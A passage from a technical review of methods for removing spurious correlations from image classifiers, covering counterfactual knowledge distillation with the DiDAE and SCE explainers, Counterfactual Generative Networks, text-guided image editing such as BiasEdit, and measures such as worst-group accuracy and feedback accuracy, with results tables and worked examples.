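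UNI's embedding is unlikely to be the main limitation. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues fine-tuned UNI on Camelyon17 patches with balanced groups, and it was more than 90% accurate in every group. This suggests that UNI can recognise the tumours when the stain does not predict them, although the amount of training data may have differed.

The explainer is a more likely limitation. Bender and Morik wrote in January 2026 that SCE is incompatible with linear classifiers on foundation models, because its smoothed surrogate must be trained from random weights, so it is unclear how the 2025 team adapted SCE to UNI. The incompatibility was one reason for developing an explainer that works directly with the embedding.

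### Editing an embedding and decoding it

That explainer is the disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) from the blond-hair comparison. It works as follows.

1. A foundation model turns the image $x$ into an embedding $z$. The model is frozen, which means that its weights never change.
2. DiDAE also computes a code for everything the embedding leaves out, such as pose, layout and texture. It does this by running a diffusion model backwards from the image to noise.
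3. A dictionary, which the researchers prepare beforehand, splits the embedding into components. Each component $k$ has a direction $v_k$ and a coefficient $c_k$, and with $\bar z$ as the average embedding,
$$z\approx \bar z+\sum_k c_k v_k.$$
4. DiDAE changes one coefficient and leaves the others alone. This gives the edited embedding $z'=z+\delta_k v_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the size of the change.
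5. The diffusion model turns the noise code back into an image, guided by $z'$ instead of $z$. The result should be the same face or piece of tissue with one feature altered.
6. DiDAE repeats steps 4 and 5 for each further direction, reusing the code from step 2.

The researchers train the diffusion model once for each kind of image, using noisy images paired with their embeddings. To explain a new classifier, DiDAE then only needs to fit a linear rule that approximates the classifier's outputs from the embeddings, which takes seconds.

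The dictionary determines what counts as one feature. If the researchers have labels for the features, they can choose perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible (orthogonal Procrustes). Without labels, they can use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. On Squares, SVD recovered the brightness of the square and of the background, but it mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions. This limitation of SVD is general, because a direction of large variation may not correspond to anything a person would name.

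### One direction at a time

DiDAE calculates its edit with one formula, whereas SCE's gradient search takes many small steps. DiDAE uses the diffusion model only to encode and decode the image. Its edit also differs from a single move across the decision boundary.

An ordinary diffusion autoencoder (DAE) is also fast, but it moves the embedding straight across the classifier's boundary. In the example above, a healthy patch from the hospital with few tumours has $t=-1$, $h=-1$ and a score of −5. The table shows several attempts to change the classifier's answer to "tumour".

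| Edit | Tissue $t$ | Stain $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Straight across the boundary | −0.41 | 1.35 | 5 |
| Stain only, January rule | −1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Tissue only, January rule | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Stain only, October rule | −1 | 2 | 7 |
| Tissue only, October rule | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Moving a patch straight across the classifier's decision boundary changes both the stain and the cells, because the classifier uses both. The teacher would see a recoloured patch with slightly more suspicious cells and might struggle to judge it. Changing only the stain gives a clear false counterfactual.

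The January rule comes from Bender and Morik. It moves the embedding along one direction until the classifier's score has the same size and the opposite sign. If $w$ contains the classifier's weights, the change is

$$\delta_k=-\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}.$$

For the stain this gives 10/4 = 2.5, and for the tissue 10/1 = 10. The less a classifier uses a feature, the further this rule moves it. A tissue value of 9 is far outside anything the diffusion model has learned to generate, so the image may be unrealistic. Bender and Morik suspected that edits sometimes produced unrealistic images.

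The October rule, from Bender and colleagues, moves a coefficient only as far as the highest or lowest value among the validation images. In the table, these limits are 3 for the tissue and 2 for the stain. The tissue edit now stays realistic but no longer changes the classifier's answer, which shows how little the classifier relies on the tissue. Because the rule limits each coefficient separately, the edited embedding as a whole may still be unrealistic.

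### What else changed between January and October

Bender and colleagues describe the January paper as a preliminary version. Besides the limit on edits, the later version has a new method for computing the noise code. The old method reconstructs the image only approximately and tends to smooth away fine detail. The new one stores the noise needed at every step, so decoding an unedited embedding returns the original image exactly. They also added dictionaries with more directions than the embedding has numbers, extended the tests from two datasets to six, and repeated the DiDAE runs of the main comparison four times.

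The table compares the two papers. As before, a counterfactual counts as usable if it changes the predictions of both the student and a separate model trained to imitate the student.

| Measure | DiDAE, January | DiDAE, October | SCE, January | SCE, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: counterfactuals per second | 64.2 | 47.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Squares: usable | 17.5% | 81.9% | 36.0% | 92.1% |
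| Squares: gain | 82.6% | 77.0% | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| Blond hair: counterfactuals per second | 12.0 | 14.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Blond hair: usable | 42.0% | 58.9% | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Blond hair: gain | 20.4% | 35.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% |

DiDAE's share of usable counterfactuals on Squares rose steeply, partly because DiDAE improved and partly because the October paper counts the better of two attempts per image, which is an easier test to pass. SCE's share also rose, from 36.0% to 92.1%. On both datasets, SCE still produced more usable counterfactuals than DiDAE, but it needed far more computation.

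More usable counterfactuals did not always mean a better correction. On Squares, DiDAE's gain fell slightly despite a higher share of usable counterfactuals. On blond hair, SCE had many more usable counterfactuals than DiDAE in October but a smaller gain. An edit that is meaningless to a person counts as usable if it fools both the student and its imitation, but it teaches the student little. Bender and colleagues therefore give the gain priority over the other measures. In a random sample of sixteen faces, they found that DiDAE usually changed hair colour or sex realistically, but they acknowledge that a blinded study with human judges is still missing.

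DiDAE made the most progress with linear classifiers on foundation models. For blond hair, CFKD's gain with such a classifier rose from 38.5% in January to 70.6% in October, and on Squares from 70.4% to 84.7%. These gains are larger than those for the small networks in October. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the classifier using the same embedding that DiDAE edits. The result is encouraging for foundation models, but it covers only classifiers that share DiDAE's embedding. A developer whose classifier uses another network would have to rely on DiDAE's linear imitation of it.

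### Back to the tissue patches

Only the October paper tests DiDAE on Camelyon17. The embeddings come from PLIP, a foundation model for pathology, and the dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few directions out of a large set. The autoencoder needed no labels for tumours or hospitals. The student was a ResNet-18 trained on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Results for DAE, FastDiME and DiDAE are means over four runs, with standard deviations for the gain, while the others are from single runs.

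| Explainer | Per second | Usable | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 1.07 | 41.8% | 16.4% | 12.5% ± 22.2 |
| DiME | 0.02 | 49.5% | 47.6% | −3.9% |
| ACE | 0.03 | 19.0% | 18.0% | 7.4% |
| FastDiME | 0.43 | 34.6% | 38.4% | 15.3% ± 3.1 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 43.0% | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| DiDAE | 0.35 | 58.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% ± 10.0 |

DiDAE had the largest gain and the most usable counterfactuals. Its sparsity was about twice SCE's, so it separated stain from tumour better, though far from completely. But its gain varied widely across only four runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its mean gain extends from about 17% to 53%, which includes SCE's 22.2%. Bender and colleagues also say that DiDAE's lead in gain is within the variation between runs.

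Perfect correlation makes this task harder than the symmetric version above, where CFKD with SCE eliminated 52.3% of the errors. It also makes DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC unusable. The experiment therefore shows that CFKD can help where those methods cannot run, but not whether DiDAE would repair the failure on the asymmetric version. Running DiDAE on that version would be a good test of the explanation suggested above, because DiDAE separates overlapping features better.

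DiDAE's speed advantage over SCE also shrinks, from a factor of roughly 2,400 on Squares to about 17 on tissue. DAE also became much slower on tissue, by a factor of about 53 compared with about 137 for DiDAE, so the extra computation needed to generate tissue images probably explains much of the drop. Even so, 1,000 counterfactuals would take DiDAE about 48 minutes and SCE about 14 hours.

### Finding the directions a classifier uses

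The October paper adds a way to search a large dictionary for confounders. DiDAE first approximates the classifier with a linear rule that uses as few directions as possible. It edits many images along each of these directions, decodes the results, and runs the original classifier on them. A changed prediction counts only if re-embedding the decoded image shows that the intended coefficient moved the right way. DiDAE then ranks the directions by the number of confirmed changes, and a person looks at pairs of images to decide which directions are confounders.

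The researchers deliberately made water jets a confounder for a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats. The linear rule predicted 444 changes of answer for the water-jet direction, and decoding the images confirmed 92 of them. It predicted 309 for another direction, but decoding confirmed only four. Without this last check, a user would have taken the second direction for an important confounder.

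Judging whole directions instead of single images saves even more work when several classifiers share a foundation model. With $Q$ directions, $J$ counterfactuals per direction and $M$ classifiers, it takes $Q$ decisions instead of $Q\times J\times M$. For example, five directions with 200 counterfactuals each and three classifiers require five decisions instead of 3,000.

Bender and colleagues also applied the search to a classifier of freight and passenger railway carriages that they had not deliberately biased. The search revealed that the classifier relied on graffiti, which an earlier study had already reported, and on a view along the rails, which was new. One round of CFKD on the rails direction raised AGA from 96.4% to 97.2%, a gain of 21.6%. The groups with visible tracks contained only 28 freight carriages and 17 passenger carriages, and the uncorrected classifier misclassified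 one of each. Classifying one more of those freight carriages correctly would add 0.9 points to AGA, more than the whole improvement.

The evidence is firmer for the planted water jets and for photographs of crocodiles and lizards in which the whole background was the confounder. On the water jets, AGA rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. On the crocodiles and lizards, CFKD with DiDAE eliminated 16.3% of the errors, but the corrected classifier still had an AGA of only 64%. RR-ClArC eliminated 10.7% of the errors, Group DRO 5.4% and DFR none, while P-ClArC made the classifier slightly worse.

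## Counterfactual Generative Networks: counterexamples made without consulting the classifier

CFKD searches for image changes that alter a particular classifier's prediction, so it has to repeat the search for every new classifier. In the main alternative, developers decide in advance which features should not matter for the task, generate images in which those features no longer accompany the class, and train on those images. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) introduces a generator for this purpose, the Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN).

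Sauer and Geiger give the example of cows. Most photographs of cows also show green pasture, so a classifier can learn to recognise the grass. They want a classifier that would still recognise a purple cow on the moon as a cow. An ordinary generator is little help because it also learns the correlations in its training images. A CGN instead builds each image from the object's shape, the object's texture and the background, and can vary each of them separately.

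### Three networks and a fixed formula

Each part has its own network, which receives a class label and some random noise. The shape network draws a mask $m$, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. The texture network fills a whole picture $f$ with the object's surface, and the background network draws a scene $b$ without the object. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

$$x = m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b.$$

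Each pixel comes from the texture where the mask is 1 and from the background where it is 0. At a soft edge with a mask value of 0.5, the pixel is an equal mixture of both.

Nobody has labelled the shape, texture and background of a million photographs, so Sauer and Geiger had to train the networks without such labels. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they started all three as copies of BigGAN, then a leading generator of images by class. During training, the three networks receive the same label and noise as an unchanged BigGAN, and the combined picture has to match BigGAN's picture. A mask of 1 everywhere would satisfy this requirement if the texture network simply copied the whole image. Three further losses discourage that:

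- **Shape.** Training penalises mask values between 0 and 1, and masks that cover too little or too much of the picture. U2-Net, a pretrained network that finds the most conspicuous object in an image, supplies the mask.
- **Texture.** A program cuts patches from the places where the mask is highest and arranges them in a grid. The texture picture has to resemble this grid, so fur or feathers gradually spread over the background and the outline disappears.
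- **Background.** U2-Net also examines the background picture, and training lowers its response until the object shrinks away.

The method therefore needs no labels for the three factors, but it relies on U2-Net, which learned to find object boundaries from 10,553 other images.

A CGN can produce realistic images without separating its factors. Sauer and Geiger switched off one loss at a time and computed the inception score, a common measure of how recognisable and varied generated images are. The complete CGN scored 130.2. Without the texture loss it scored 198.4, close to BigGAN's 202.9, but only because the mask had spread over almost the whole image and the texture network was copying BigGAN.

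### A dog with a viper's skin

Once the networks are trained, each can receive a different label. *Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"* (Bagad, Hilders and colleagues, 2022) includes an example with the shape of a Malinois (a Belgian sheepdog), the texture of a viper and the background of a spider. The formula fills the dog's outline with snakeskin and puts it in front of a scene typical of spider photographs. With 1,000 classes, there are $1{,}000^3$, or a billion, possible combinations.

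Sauer and Geiger call these images counterfactuals because they show, for example, how an object would look against another background. Generating them does not require a classifier's predictions. The correct class follows from how the image was made, so no teacher has to judge it. If shape defines the class, for instance, an image generated with the shape of a Malinois is labelled as a Malinois.

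The generator draws the three labels independently, so texture and background don't predict the shape at all among the recombined images. Suppose there are two classes and one confounder with two values, all equally common. If a share $q$ of the training set consists of recombined images and the real images have correlation $r$, the whole set has

$$r'=(1-q)\,r.$$

When half the images are recombined, a correlation of 0.96 falls to 0.48. Adding more recombined images brings the correlation closer to zero but never makes it negative, whereas repeatedly flipping the confounder in real images can create the opposite shortcut.

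### Results on digits and photographs

The first tests used versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In Colored MNIST, the digit's colour predicts the class during training. Double-Colored MNIST adds a background colour, and Wildlife MNIST uses textures instead of colours. In the test images, only the shape predicts the class, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with Bagad and colleagues' results in the last two rows.

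| Training images | Colored | Double-colored | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Original and ordinary generated | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Original and recombined | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Original and recombined, repeated | 95.9 | 85.5 | 62.8 |
| Recombined only, repeated | 92.3 | 86.5 | 81.4 |

Ordinary generated images barely helped, since they carry the same correlations as the originals. The recombination made the difference.

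Bagad and colleagues also noticed that the paper seems to describe training on original and recombined images together, while the published code used only recombined ones. The choice mattered most on Wildlife MNIST, where adding the originals lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. We would expect a drop from the formula above, because the originals bring back some of the correlation. But on colored MNIST, adding them raised accuracy slightly. The team ran most experiments only once.

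For ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger didn't want to discard texture altogether, because it is often useful. They trained a classifier with three output layers, one for each factor, and averaged their predictions. To see what each layer relied on, they tested it on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. An ordinary classifier predicted the shape's class in 21.4% of cases, the new shape layer in 54.8% and the texture layer in 16.7%. With the layers combined, accuracy on normal photographs fell slightly, from 76.1% to 74.0%.

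A second test swapped the backgrounds of images from nine broad classes. The ordinary classifier scored 86.2% when the new background came from the same class and 78.9% when it was random, a gap of 7.3 points. Training with the CGN reduced the gap to 3.3 points, mostly because accuracy on matching backgrounds fell by 2.8 points. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, to 80.1%.

Bagad and colleagues repeated the work on a much smaller version of ImageNet and found a similar pattern for shape and texture. They found the recombined photographs easy to interpret but "highly unrealistic". Training took them about 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 12 hours in the original paper, and would have taken more than 200 hours with the default settings.

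### When the factors don't fit

A CGN's developers must know the factors and how to separate them. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) criticises this fixed design because it does not extend to cases where the number of factors is unknown. Sauer and Geiger also mention medical images, which often have no clear foreground and background. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) adds that using a BigGAN for every factor can be computationally demanding, although 20 hours on one processor is modest if a pretrained BigGAN is available.

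The datasets used to test CFKD show how much the choice of factors matters. A CGN should work well on Squares if its developers declared the square's brightness, which is part of its texture, to be the causal feature. A watermark in the corner of a face image could count as background. But hair and make-up both belong to the foreground, and a hospital's stain colours the whole image. Follicle size would be part of the mask, so large outlines would still be correlated with growing follicles, and cutting the texture into patches could break up the layers of granulosa cells that define the class. These are expectations, because Bender and colleagues did not include a CGN in their comparison.

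### Editing by instruction

Image editors that follow written instructions make the fixed division into three parts unnecessary. A developer can ask for the same face with a different gender, or the same bird in a forest. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) still isolates the causal part of an image, but uses a text-to-image model to combine it with elements from other classes, then retrains the classifier on the results.

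Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, also automate the choice of what to edit. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, lists keywords for every training image. For each class, the program keeps the keywords that make the class more likely. It then picks the one with the highest mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the class:

$$\mathrm{MI}(Z;W)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid W).$$

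Here $Z$ records whether an image belongs to the class, $W$ records whether it has the keyword, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If "woman" applied to 95% of young faces and 5% of an equal number of old ones, it would provide 0.71 bits of information. A keyword like "snow" that appeared in only one of 1,000 images would provide about 0.001 bits, so the program would ignore it.

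The program makes two edited versions of each image. One changes the confounder but keeps the class, and the other does the reverse. A young woman becomes a young man in the first and an old woman in the second, and both results belong to minority groups.

Seo and colleagues tested this with training data that contained no images breaking the usual pairing. Each score below is the mean of two accuracies, in per cent, one on images that follow the pairing and one on images that break it, averaged over three runs.

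| Dataset | Class | Confounder | Original data | With text-to-image pictures | With edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.3 | 69.1 | 94.0 |
| BFFHQ | age | gender | 68.6 | 62.0 | 80.7 |
| Dogs & Cats | species | fur brightness | 58.7 | 61.8 | 78.0 |
| Waterbirds | bird type | background | 58.4 | 62.0 | 74.9 |

The gain does not come from having more images, since scores fell by at most 4.9 points when the team cut the enlarged dataset back to its original size. Editing images worked much better than generating new ones from edited captions, because a caption loses details such as pose and camera angle. On BFFHQ faces, the images generated from captions even reduced accuracy.

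The corrected classifiers were still weak on images that broke the pairing. They classified 62.5% of these images correctly for faces, 59.0% for dogs and cats, and 58.3% for birds. The uncorrected classifiers were right on only 20% to 38%, but random guessing would be right on 50%.

BiasEdit also improved accuracy with two designated confounders at once, a setting the main CFKD experiments don't include. On face images where smiling was correlated with being both female and young, it raised worst group accuracy (WGA) from 46.9% to 63.4%, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method.

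The images alone can't determine which feature defines the class, as with Squares at a perfect correlation. BiasEdit relies on the class name, which it removes from the list of possible confounders. The class name thus serves part of the teacher's function in CFKD. BiasEdit can find only confounders that a vision-language model mentions. It is plausible that a model would mention "woman" or "forest", but doubtful that it would mention a slight shift in brightness. BiasEdit also examines only the dataset, so it can't show whether a given classifier uses the keyword.

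### Exact edits and generated ones

An image generator told to change the background may not do so. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured how much this matters by comparing generated edits with exact ones. A program makes an exact edit by recombining the known parts of a composite picture, for example by placing a cut-out bird on another landscape. The table shows WGA in per cent and includes DFR, which needs group labels, for comparison.

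| Dataset | Uncorrected | Generated edits | Exact edits | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 | 89.6 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 | 86.9 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 44.8 | 42.8 | not available | 89.9 |

Exact edits outperformed DFR on all three datasets where they were possible, but generated edits did worse than DFR on all four. The editor rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background. The rest were near-copies, which do not weaken the correlation.

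*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a text-guided editor may also make unintended changes, even when the requested edit is minor, because it may rely on correlations in its training data. For instance, it might add glasses when prompted to make a face older.

Mistakes of this kind are harmful if they alter the class. Alavi deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited images while keeping the old label. When the edits covered the background but not the watermark, this lowered WGA from 93.4% to 63.4%. Images made in advance may not need CFKD's teacher, but if an editor made them, a person or program still has to check them.

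### The cost of leaving out a factor

Correcting only some of the confounders can make a classifier worse on particular groups. Suppose a bird's appearance adds 3 to the score for the correct class, while the background adds or subtracts 4 and the watermark 2, depending on whether they fit the class. A bird with a misleading background and a helpful watermark scores

$$3-4+2=1,$$

so the classifier is right. If training removes only the watermark's influence, the score falls to −1 and the classifier is wrong. The watermark had been compensating for the background.

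Alavi proves for a simplified linear model that correcting more confounders never lowers worst-group accuracy (WGA), although accuracy on individual groups can fall. The results on birds with watermarks fit this pattern. Correcting only the watermark reduced accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised WGA from 66.5% to 85.8%. Correcting both confounders raised WGA to 98.2%. A developer who has to name the factors in advance therefore doesn't need a complete list, but an omission can hurt some groups even as WGA improves.

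### Random variations

The least directed option is to vary images without specifying which factor to change. DiffAug, an untargeted augmentation method that Bender and colleagues included in their 2025 comparison, randomly varies the training images using the same diffusion model as CFKD's explainer. The table gives its results as average group accuracy (AGA) in per cent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DiffAug | CFKD |
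|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, with watermark | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

A random variation usually keeps both the class and the confounder, so the correlation persists. The watermark may be an exception because it is small and often faint. If adding and removing noise changed its opacity at random in some faces, the variations would weaken the correlation. A bright background that fills most of the picture is much more likely to remain. This would explain why DiffAug helped most with the watermark, though Bender and colleagues don't report how the variations changed it.

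The three unchanged results are odd, since retraining almost always moves a score by at least a few tenths of a point. Perhaps the researchers chose the final model by validation accuracy and ended up with the original student each time. In that case, the table would not show how the variations affected the retrained students.

DiffAug is a weak example of augmentation that ignores the classifier. It has no information about which feature is spurious, whereas CFKD gets information about the classes from a teacher. A stronger baseline would be a generative editor instructed to make the watermark bolder or fainter. For the watermark, a developer wouldn't need a generative model, because a few lines of code could paste it onto every face at a random opacity. Alavi's results with exact edits suggest this would work very well.

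### Choosing between the two

Making images in advance makes the most sense when developers know the confounder and can change it reliably. They make the images once and can use them for any number of classifiers. CFKD, by contrast, takes about 56 hours for one round on Squares, so one round for each of five classifiers would take about 280 hours on a single processor, and a teacher would have to judge five sets of images. *SAGE* (2026) also uses generated images, balanced over subgroups, in place of the group-labelled set that DFR requires.

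The extra work provides information about the classifier. In the toxicology project, it revealed that follicle size was a factor, which nobody had listed as something to vary. I would therefore use guided images to find an unknown confounder, and switch to exact edits once it is identified and a program can change it.

Alavi's method already combines parts of both approaches. It compares images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about with ones it classifies confidently, and language models turn the differences into hypotheses such as "the background matters". The method then edits images to test these hypotheses and keeps the ones whose edits change the classifier's output more than irrelevant edits do. This identified the background and the watermark on the bird photographs, and gender on the blond-hair task. Unlike a gradient search, the method can reuse the same editor for any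 classifier. But it could not correct for gender on the blond-hair task, because an automatic audit rejected the direct gender edit in one of three runs and the other two runs retained no edits.

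## How success is measured and how far the results can be trusted

The case for CFKD depends mainly on average group accuracy (AGA). Measuring AGA requires group labels, which developers cannot supply if they don't know the confounder. AGA can also rise while the classifier gets worse on its weakest group. Researchers therefore also report worst group accuracy (WGA), compare counterfactuals from before and after the correction, and count how many counterfactuals a teacher accepts.

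### When AGA rises and WGA falls

On the symmetric blond-hair task, DFR lowered WGA from 38.2% to 35.8% but raised AGA from 72.7% to 73.1%, because accuracy in the other three groups rose by an average of 1.3 points. The drop in WGA amounts to four of 165 blond men, so it could be chance. Group DRO provides a clearer case on the symmetric watermarked faces, where it raised AGA by 5 points while correct answers in the worst group fell from about 354 to 233 out of 4,850.

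Delzer and Bender count a result like DFR's as an improvement because they treat all groups as equally important. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a hospital that considers missed tumours worse than false alarms would need to see all four group accuracies.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) tends to be too low when groups are small, because it is the lowest of the group accuracies, and accuracies measured on few images vary more by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% in each of four groups, its expected WGA would be 68% with 12 test images per group and 79.4% with 4,850.

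The worst group can also change after correction. On the asymmetric version of Squares, the uncorrected student did worst on bright squares with dark backgrounds, but after one DFR run it did worst on dark squares with bright backgrounds. WGA rose from 12.0% to 45.2%, but the two figures describe different groups.

### Looking at counterfactuals before and after

New counterfactuals generated for a corrected student can show which features it relies on, without any group labels. In the examples that Bender and colleagues published in 2025, the explainer switches from changing the confounder to changing the causal feature on Squares, both face tasks and the follicles.

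A handful of examples can't establish how often counterfactuals shift from changing the confounder to changing the causal feature. Even if ten randomly chosen counterfactuals all changed the causal feature, up to 26% of the rest could still change the confounder (at 95% confidence). Published examples are also rarely a random sample.

Some images are hard to interpret even for the people who made them. In 2023, Bender and colleagues used CFKD to correct a classifier that had to distinguish benign muscle from cancer-associated stroma (the connective tissue around a tumour) in images of the colon and rectum. They had made the strength of one dye, hematoxylin, a confounder by correlating it with the tissue type. CFKD improved accuracy on test images without this correlation, but they left open whether the classifier's new strategy made medical sense.

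Delzer and Bender had the same difficulty when CFKD failed on the asymmetric tissue patches. They could not tell what was wrong with the counterfactuals, which looked plausible. The changes were concentrated between the cells and did not resemble random noise.

### The Spurious Correlation Latching Score

A program can inspect far more counterfactuals than a person can, if it has been trained to recognise the confounder. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, introduced the Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS) for this purpose. They train a separate classifier $d$ to detect the confounder and compare its output on an image $x$ with its output on the counterfactual $x_{cf}$:

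$$\mathrm{SCLS}=\lvert d(x)-d(x_{cf})\rvert.$$

If the detector is 95% confident that an X-ray contains a pacemaker and 10% confident after the change, the score is 0.85. A high score means the counterfactual added or removed the confounder, so a low score is better.

Kumar and colleagues tested the score on two collections of chest X-rays. For the first, which was used to detect pneumonia, they pasted a black dot into the centre of most of the sick patients' images and a few of the healthy ones. The second was used to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Its confounder was real medical devices, which appeared in about 91% of the sick patients' images and 9% of the healthy ones. They compared ordinary training with Group DRO.

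| Measure | Dot, ordinary | Dot, Group DRO | Devices, ordinary | Devices, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLS | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Change in the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Structural similarity to the original | 98.03 | 98.44 | 98.21 | 98.36 |

The two standard measures of counterfactuals barely distinguish the classifiers, but SCLS separates them clearly. Group DRO was also more accurate on the minority groups, which supports the score's interpretation. Kumar and colleagues don't explain what the ± values represent. Their detector was perfect for the dots but less reliable for the devices, with an AUC of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

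However, SCLS depends on the generator as well as the classifier. *DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a classifier that relied heavily on a black dot. It was right on only 2.2% of sick patients without a dot and 8% of healthy ones with a dot. Its SCLS was 0.739 with an ordinary diffusion-based explainer, but the same classifier scored 0.058 when a dot detector steered the explainer away from changing the dot. A low SCLS alone therefore doesn't prove that a classifier ignores the confounder.

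For the same reason, scores from different set-ups are not comparable. For example, Fathi and colleagues measured 0.201 for an ordinary classifier of pleural effusion with medical devices as the confounder, which is slightly better than the 0.22 Kumar and colleagues reported for their classifier after correcting it.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) uses a related measure, the relative change in the output of a separate land-or-water background classifier when it is given counterfactuals made for a bird classifier. The change was 0.35 for a bird classifier that relied on the background and 0.25 for one trained with Group DRO, so by this measure Group DRO removed less than a third of the reliance.

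Both measures could test whether CFKD had removed a known confounder. But they need a detector for that confounder, and training one normally requires the labels that CFKD is designed to work without.

### Feedback accuracy

CFKD needs a way to choose between students when nobody has labelled the confounder, and ordinary validation accuracy would favour the wrong ones. In 2023, Bender and colleagues proposed feedback accuracy instead:

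$$\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{feedback}}=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of counterfactuals generated from validation images, and $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number the teacher accepts as true. If 200 faces yield one counterfactual each and the mouth changes in 150 of them, feedback accuracy is 75%. A student that relied only on the watermark would score close to zero. The score should approach 100% as the student's strategy gets closer to the teacher's, because the two agree more often.

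Bender and colleagues support this measure with two plots. The first comes from the blond-hair task with a brightness shift that matched the class in every training image. The student's validation accuracy started above the oracle teacher's accuracy on unbiased test images. As CFKD corrected the student, its validation accuracy fell, while feedback accuracy and the student's accuracy on those test images rose together. The fall is expected because a student that stops using a perfect shortcut has to classify images by hair color, which is harder.

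In the second plot, from the colorectal tissue, feedback accuracy peaked at the same point as accuracy on the unbiased test images, but validation accuracy peaked elsewhere. A developer who used feedback accuracy to decide when to stop would therefore have chosen the best student.

This is good evidence against validation accuracy, but weaker evidence for feedback accuracy. Any two quantities that both improve during a correction will be correlated, even if one is not a precise guide to the other. The brightness experiment ran for at most 12 rounds, and Bender and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. A stronger test would be to train many students that rely on the confounder to different degrees and check whether feedback accuracy ranks them in the same order as test accuracy. Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 study by Delzer and Bender reports its students' feedback accuracies,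 so readers can't make this comparison from the later results.

### How feedback accuracy can mislead

A student can have perfect feedback accuracy and still rely on a confounder that the explainer never changes. Suppose a student adds a mouth score, from −2 (frowning) to 2 (smiling), to a brightness score, from −1 to 1, and predicts "smiling" if the total is positive. The explainer is biased towards changing small regions, so it only ever changes the mouth. Given an unsmiling face with a mouth score of −1 and a brightness of −1, it raises the mouth score to 1.5. The total becomes 0.5 and the teacher accepts the result. If the teacher accepts the result for every validation image, feedback accuracy is 100%. But a slight frown of −0.5 in a picture with a brightness of 1 also totals 0.5, so the student misclassifies it as smiling.

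The same explainer makes the training images. If it never changes the brightness, CFKD does not correct the student's reliance on brightness or detect that it remains. A similar problem occurs when an explainer changes the confounder and the causal feature together, which may have happened with the tissue patches.

Feedback accuracy can also miss a slightly misplaced decision boundary. Suppose a student ignores the background on Squares but puts the boundary between dark and bright at 0.6 instead of 0.5. To make a dark square bright, the explainer raises it above 0.6. To make a bright square dark, the explainer lowers it past the boundary until the student is confident, perhaps to 0.45. The teacher accepts both changes, but the student still misclassifies every square between 0.5 and 0.6.

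The teacher's mistakes matter less if they are equally common for all students. Let $a$ be the share of counterfactuals that are really true, $r$ the chance that the teacher rejects a true one and $w$ the chance that the teacher wrongly accepts a false one. The measured feedback accuracy is then

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)\,w.$$

If both error rates are 10%, a student with a real share of 30% scores 34%, and one with a real share of 90% scores 82%. The gap shrinks, but the better student still scores higher.

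The students' ranking can reverse if the teacher is prone to the same mistake as one of them. Suppose 70% of student A's counterfactuals are true, but only 40% of student B's. The teacher rejects 10% of the true counterfactuals from both students and accepts 10% of A's false ones. B's false counterfactuals use a confounder that also misleads the teacher, who accepts 60% of them. A then scores 66% and B scores 72%, so CFKD would keep the worse student. Such one-sided label errors would also harm ordinary training.

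### The 2026 comparison

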